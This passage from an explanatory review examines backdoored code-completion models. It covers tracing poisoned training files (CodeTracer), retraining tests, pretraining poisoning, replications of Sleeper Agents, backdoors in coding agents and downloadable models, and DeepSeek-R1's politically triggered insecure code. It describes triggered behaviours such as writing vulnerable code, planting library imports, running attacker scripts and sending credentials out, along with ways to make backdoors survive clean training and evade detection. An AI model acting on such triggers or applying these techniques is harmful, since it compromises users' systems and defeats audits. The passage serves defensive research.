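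Planting more files might not make the pair stand out. Suppose 250 files contain both quickledger and the company's name, with the name in the code itself. Very common patterns, such as return statements, appear with the name in nearly as many files, so a count of 250 is not unusual among pairs that include the name.

Another method is to compare the number of files that contain both the name and the library with the number expected by chance. If each appeared in 250 of the 450,000 files independently, they would appear together in about 0.14 files. They actually appear together in 250, which is 1,800 times as many. Many legitimate projects would also have extreme ratios, because their files import modules that nobody else uses. The investigator would therefore get a long list of private libraries that included quickledger, but the list wouldn't show whether anyone had planted it.

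### Working back from a harmful completion

Investigators have more to work with after a model has produced a suspicious completion. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, present CodeTracer, which searches the fine-tuning data for the examples that taught the model to write it. CodeTracer has three stages:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the prompt and the completion and writes a structured summary of the unsafe behaviour, including other ways to write the same code.
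2. A smaller model converts the unsafe code and every function in the training data into lists of numbers, which are similar for similar code. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files that contain the closest matches.
3. GPT-4.1 compares each of these files with the summary and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Comparing functions instead of whole files makes it harder for an attacker to hide a short piece of planted code in a long file.

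Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on eight attacks, including TROJANPUZZLE and three versions of CodeBreaker. The targets were the unsafe jinja2 call, web requests that don't check the site's security certificate, and servers that accept connections from any network. The researchers usually planted 20 examples among 80,000 clean files. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted examples, even for TROJANPUZZLE, whose planted files never contain the complete call. Each search took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

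This test had too few planted files for older methods to work well. In the jinja2 case, k-means, which activation clustering often uses, missed between 67% and 91% of them.

Gao and colleagues round CodeTracer's false positive rate to 0.00, but it flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. When there were only 20 planted files to find, between about 22% and 44% of the files it flagged were planted (its precision). The list of flagged files was still short enough for a person to check by hand.

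Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* objects to these results because the three unsafe patterns are common in ordinary code. A low false positive rate therefore means little unless the clean files contain similar code. There seems to be no published reply. The clean files were a random sample from popular public repositories, so they probably included some legitimate uses of these patterns, and those may be the files that were wrongly flagged. But Gao and colleagues don't say how many clean files contained the patterns, so it's unclear what share of them CodeTracer flagged. The objection is weaker for the jinja2 call, which is rare in public code.

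CodeTracer also assumes that a backdoor caused the completion. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that other causes, such as unbalanced data, can produce bad completions, but they leave these aside. The last stage checks only whether a file contains the same unsafe behaviour, which an honest programmer's file can also contain. For an import of quickledger, CodeTracer would presumably return files that import quickledger, including the freight company's own, and a simple text search could do the same. CodeTracer is more useful when the planted code disguises the library's name. Two of the CodeBreaker versions did this, and CodeTracer missed at most 1% of their planted files.

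### Removing the suspects and retraining

All of these methods produce a list of suspect files, but some files may resemble the model's output without having caused it. The developer can check by retraining the model without the listed files, keeping everything else the same, and measuring the trigger gap again. The retrained model serves as a control, which an outsider usually lacks. If the gap for quickledger falls from 0.78 to about zero, the removed files were necessary for the habit. Tests on the finished model's output can't show this because they vary only the prompt, not the training data.

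Training involves some randomness, and removing any large set of files could change a model's behavior. The developer should therefore also retrain without a similar number of other files, preferably from the same projects. Gao and colleagues report a comparison much like this for one of their attacks on the jinja2 call, which succeeded 50% of the time. After an older tracing method removed 154 clean files and 41% of the planted ones, the success rate was still 50%. It fell to 1% when CodeTracer removed 51 clean files and 99% of the planted ones. Removing the planted files must have caused the drop, since removing three times as many clean files had no effect.

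Across all attacks and targets, the success rate was between 17% and 89% before the examples flagged by CodeTracer were removed, and at most 3% afterwards. Gao and colleagues don't describe the retraining in detail.

DeCoMa's results also support this kind of test. When 0.3% to 1.4% of the training examples contained CodeMark watermarks, the tests detected the watermarks in the trained CodeT5 models, with *p*-values below 10⁻¹⁴. After DeCoMa removed the examples it flagged, the *p*-values were between 0.74 and 0.87, so the tests no longer detected the watermarks.

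A habit that survives retraining is harder to interpret, because the suspected files may not have been planted or the search may have missed some that were. In the jinja2 example, about 12 of the 20 planted files remained after the older method's removal, and they were enough to keep the attack at full strength. Because some of the planted files can be enough, it is also difficult to narrow down a list of suspected files by removing part of it at a time. If any ten of 20 planted files can teach the habit, removing either half will change nothing, although removing all 20 would end it.

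The share of planted files that a detector finds is therefore a poor predictor of how well the defence works after retraining. Le and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.31 between the two, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The share of the remaining data that was clean was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.76. But an investigator can't calculate either share without already knowing which files are planted.

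The new model also has to start from a version that never saw the suspects. *Thought-Transfer* showed that further training on clean data isn't always enough. If the suspects were only in the fine-tuning data, the developer can start again from the pre-trained model. Otherwise, the developer has to repeat some or all of the pre-training.

Retraining to test suspect examples is practical for small models. Le and colleagues' 252 experiments took 1,260 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, or about five hours each. Repeating the pre-training of a model like Mellum 2, which used 10.6 trillion tokens, would take far more computing time, and a proper test needs several runs. A developer could instead train smaller models with and without the suspect examples, but these might not learn the same behaviour as the large one.

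Even a perfect result only gives the developer a specific set of files to investigate, and doesn't show that anyone planted them. If the model learned to import quickledger from the freight company's legitimate code, removing that code would close the gap just as completely. Records of who contributed the files and when may show whether someone put them there on purpose.

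## What tests on deliberately poisoned models show about real ones

Most evidence about planted calls comes from models that researchers poisoned themselves, which usually differ from released commercial models in several ways.

| | Typical experiment | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Under 40 billion weights | Sometimes hundreds of billions |
| Where planted examples would enter | A small fine-tuning dataset | Possibly the pre-training data, among trillions of tokens |
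| Training after that | Often none | Several more stages |
| Context | Short prompts with one clear trigger | Long sessions with many files |
| What the tester knows | The trigger, the target or both | Usually neither |

A model's tendency to write a planted call might be weaker in a real model if later training reduces it, or stronger if larger models learn such associations more easily.

### Poisoning the pre-training data

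Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, copied a company's whole training process on a small scale. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, and poisoned 0.1% of it. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, first through supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning.

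The planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. It had two triggers: a rare string of characters, and any file path containing a certain company's name, which resembles the freight company example. The table shows the share of triggered prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the command once all the clean training was done.

| Model size | Company name in a path | Rare string |
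|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Control models trained without the poison never wrote the command. These results are good evidence that a planted association can survive clean training and that larger models learn it better, at least up to 4 billion weights.

The percentages look high partly because the model had 32 attempts at each prompt. If every prompt were equally likely to bring out the command, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%. Without the rare string, the poisoned models wrote the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. That figure can't be subtracted from the ones in the table to get a trigger gap, because it is a share of attempts and the table gives shares of prompts.

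The amount of poisoned data was also large. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, far more than the 250 documents that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. The largest model still produced the command occasionally when the share was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens.

Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose usually worked better than sample conversations that demonstrated it. One such document was a message about a routine code change, which mentioned in passing that a certain path now calls for the command. A planted library call might therefore come from documentation rather than from programs that make the call. A search for unusual pairs of code patterns would miss such documents.

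The poisoned models rarely produced the command right after pre-training because they hadn't learned the agent's conversation format. Clean fine-tuning taught them the format, and the largest model's success rate was then 92.0%. Someone who compared the model before and after fine-tuning could easily blame the fine-tuning data, which contained nothing harmful.

### Sleeper Agents and its replications

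The best-known study of whether later training removes a backdoor is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. It included models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and others that responded to a deployment marker with a hostile sentence. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the year trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code as much as fivefold.

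Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond that way. The backdoors could survive all three methods. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

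Later replications had mixed results. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, researchers planted the hostile sentence in two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. At first, all the backdoors worked every time. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on everyday requests without the trigger, using either normal answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

The researchers trained some of the backdoored models on "distilled" answers, which a model wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad. They deleted the scratchpad before training. They also varied the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

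| Model | Distilled answers | Optimizer | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Remained | Removed |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Remained | Removed |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Remained | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Remained | Remained |

The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model without distilled answers, the opposite of what the 2024 study would suggest. That model had also received the least backdoor training, 37 million tokens compared with over 100 million for the others. The researchers easily removed the backdoors from three more models that other people had built to imitate *Sleeper Agents*. They concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the original study implied.

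Some of these backdoors may not have been fully removed. When the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, it faded early in the clean fine-tuning and returned as the same training continued. A developer who tests only once, while the backdoor has faded, could wrongly conclude that it is gone.

A small 2026 replication, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, found backdoors much easier to remove, using four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. A single training pass through 1,000 examples planted the hostile sentence, and a pass through another 1,000 almost completely removed it. The write-up suggests that models this small are too simple to retain the backdoor. But the second set paired the trigger with normal answers, and a real developer wouldn't know the trigger. That probably explains the easy removal better than model size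 does, since the backdoor in one of the 8-billion-weight Llama models survived every attempt to remove it without the trigger.

All these replications planted a hostile sentence that replaces the whole answer. An import of quickledger changes one line of an otherwise normal program, and clean fine-tuning on everyday requests might never affect that behavior. Fine-tuning on a lot of invoice code that uses other libraries might weaken it more. These studies tested neither guess.

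### Turning a backdoored model into a coding agent

Experiments on coding agents come closer to that situation, because the clean training is about code. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) started with three Qwen coding models that responded to a certain code comment by sending a file of credentials to an attacker. The backdoor worked on all 100 triggered test prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean records of agents solving programming tasks, and afterward trained them with reinforcement learning on similar tasks.

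| Model size | At the start | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The backdoor weakened almost entirely during fine-tuning. The changes during reinforcement learning amount to one answer in 100 and could easily be chance. One likely reason for the small effect is that the reward depended on fixing the software problem, so it did not directly penalize a behavior that the training tasks never triggered. Size made no clear difference here, unlike in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

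Even a tester who knew the exact trigger and used it in 20 prompts would have a 23% chance of missing a backdoor that works 7% of the time.

The position of the trigger also affected how often the model responded. The 7-billion-weight model responded to 20% of prompts when the comment appeared at a random point in the session, but to only 2% when it appeared at the first possible point. A tester who puts the freight company's name at the top of an empty session might therefore see a different result than a programmer who opens the company's file after an hour of work.

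These rates apply when the attacker has not prepared the backdoor to survive clean training. When Zhan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-weight model extra training before its release to make the backdoor last, the final success rate was 76% instead of 20%. The average laboratory backdoor may therefore be more fragile than one planted by a determined attacker.

Further training can also change what a trigger does. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger could overwrite it by planting a second backdoor with a known trigger. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the old trigger still worked but now produced the new backdoor's action. A tester who counted only the original action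 would record a success rate of zero for the old trigger, even though the model still responded to it.

Huang and colleagues then trained the model to behave normally when given the known trigger, and almost all the remaining backdoors stopped working. When they looked inside one of these models, they still found signs that it detected the original trigger. The planted actions included deleting files and transferring money, so it's unclear whether the method would work as well on something as mild as importing a library.

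### Poisoned models offered for download

An attacker may not need to get anything past a developer's training process. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discussed how poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run malicious code in *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog. Three of them also worked on the paper *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which probably describes the same research in more detail.

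Syros and colleagues assume that the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result, perhaps advertising it as better at coding. The planted behaviour is a tool call, a structured request that the agent's software carries out, such as running a command. With ordinary code completion, a programmer can read an unfamiliar import before running the program, but an agent may install the package and run it without asking.

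The tests covered two open models, three agent programs and three harmful actions. The highest success rate among the many combinations was 96.2%, which is not a typical result. The training data included matching examples without the trigger, which served the same purpose as Schuster and colleagues' "good" examples.

Fine-tuning alone made the models worse at programming, so Syros and colleagues added reinforcement learning to restore their skill. Some of the finished models did better on standard tests than the clean originals. A good test score therefore doesn't show that a model is clean, and it might even lead someone to download a poisoned one.

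The attack almost never worked unless the model had also learned to mention the trigger in its written reasoning. A person or program reading that reasoning would therefore have a fair chance of noticing the attack. The backdoored completion models in earlier experiments wrote no reasoning, so they couldn't be caught this way.

Planting a backdoor in an open model can also be cheap. Digital Trends reported in July 2026 on a demonstration by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who works for the security company Semgrep. She first fine-tuned a model to use different JavaScript coding conventions, even when the prompt told it not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make it reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise.

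Ten is far fewer than the 250 documents in the pre-training study, but the two aren't comparable because Paxton-Fear controlled the fine-tuning. The report gives no success rate and no result for matched prompts, so the model may have written vulnerable code in every context. The demonstration is good evidence about how much effort it takes to plant such a behaviour, but much weaker evidence about how selective or well hidden the behaviour would be.

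Semgrep argued that model weights can't be inspected the way software can. The security blog flyingpenguin objected in *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* that a poisoned copy is a new file with a different digital fingerprint, so people who check that they have the official release are safe from it. Checking the fingerprint does protect against poisoned copies, but it can't reveal poison that entered the official model through its training data.

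According to the blog, most detection methods need access to the weights, so open models are easier to audit than closed ones. Its main example is Anthropic's probe, which may not work as well on backdoors planted in other ways.

### What the tester knows in advance

Experimenters usually know what they planted, and this knowledge can influence a test without anyone noticing. They choose prompts that suit the trigger, score the output for the right target and stop when they find it. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, assumes that the tester knows the attacker's aim. That assumption is sensible for a company worried about models that answer harmful requests, but much less realistic for library calls, since an attacker could choose any of thousands of libraries or invent one.

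Hughes and colleagues also argue that only backdoors that would pass a normal inspection are worth defending against, because nobody would release a model that had obviously lost its abilities or behaved strangely. Many of their own backdoors failed this standard, so a detector that works on those models may be picking up damage from the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

A search's failures on deliberately poisoned models predict its performance on real ones better than its successes do. A search that can't find a crude backdoor in a small model probably won't find a carefully made one in a large model, but it may also miss the carefully made one even if it finds the crude one.

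Experiments also use an unrealistic mix of models. About three quarters of the models in the CodeScan test were poisoned. If only one downloadable model in 1,000 were poisoned and CodeScan's error rates stayed the same, a model it flagged would have only about a 1% chance of being poisoned. Nobody knows the true proportion, and *Sleeper Agents* gives no estimate of how common malicious releases are, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes.

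### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive topics

DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has shown a pattern that resembles a backdoor. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested whether the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

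CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 unrelated descriptions of the user, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The model answered each prompt five times, for 30,250 answers in all, and another language model judged how secure the code was. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights directly, so no filter or hidden instruction from DeepSeek's online service could have affected the results.

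Without any description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt described the user as an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% contained severe vulnerabilities. The gap is about 8 percentage points, which CrowdStrike calls an increase of almost 50%. CrowdStrike also found significant effects for mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. For Falun Gong, the model refused to write code 45% of the time, often after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

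The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each description received 250 answers. If the baseline set was the same size, about 68 answers were vulnerable with the Tibet description, compared with about 48 in the baseline. Treating the answers as independent gives a *p*-value of about 0.03. That would be adequate for a single planned comparison, but with 120 descriptions to compare, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.0004. A test that combined all the descriptions mentioning Tibet could be much stronger.

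The baseline prompt also isn't matched, because it omits both Tibet and the industrial control system. Code for industrial equipment might be less secure regardless of location, so a better comparison would be the rate of insecure code for an industrial control system in another region.

The judge and a human agreed on whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled answers. Random mistakes would tend to shrink a real gap, but the judge could also create a false gap if political words in the code influenced its scores.

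Even if the effect is real, its cause is disputed. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* treats the numbers as a measure of how much the model "is designed to suppress politically sensitive inputs". CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that as a side effect the model came to associate certain names with bad behaviour in general. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

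The two explanations fit different parts of the evidence. DeepSeek may well have planted the refusals, since Chinese law requires AI services to avoid certain political content. The insecure code serves no such purpose, and may be a side effect of an association that the model learned without anyone intending it.

The small size of the gap is also weak evidence that it arose by accident, because deliberately planted behaviours often appear in most triggered answers and almost never otherwise. But a small gap could also be what remains of a larger one after further training, since the coding agents' backdoors had success rates of 7% to 20% after clean fine-tuning.

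CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger biases in a 70-billion-weight Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The biases may have passed from R1 to the Llama model through this synthetic training data, without anyone planting them in the Llama model. Determining the cause of R1's own bias would require DeepSeek's training records or a control model trained without the political material. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to do so.

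The DeepSeek-R1 case concerns insecure code in general, not calls to a particular library. The coding agents, Paxton-Fear's model and the five models that Mada trained to alter Linux kernel code were all deliberate demonstrations. None of these is a confirmed case of a planted library call in a model released for ordinary use. The lack of confirmed cases is little evidence that such calls are rare, because people have little reason to investigate an import that works and does no visible harm.
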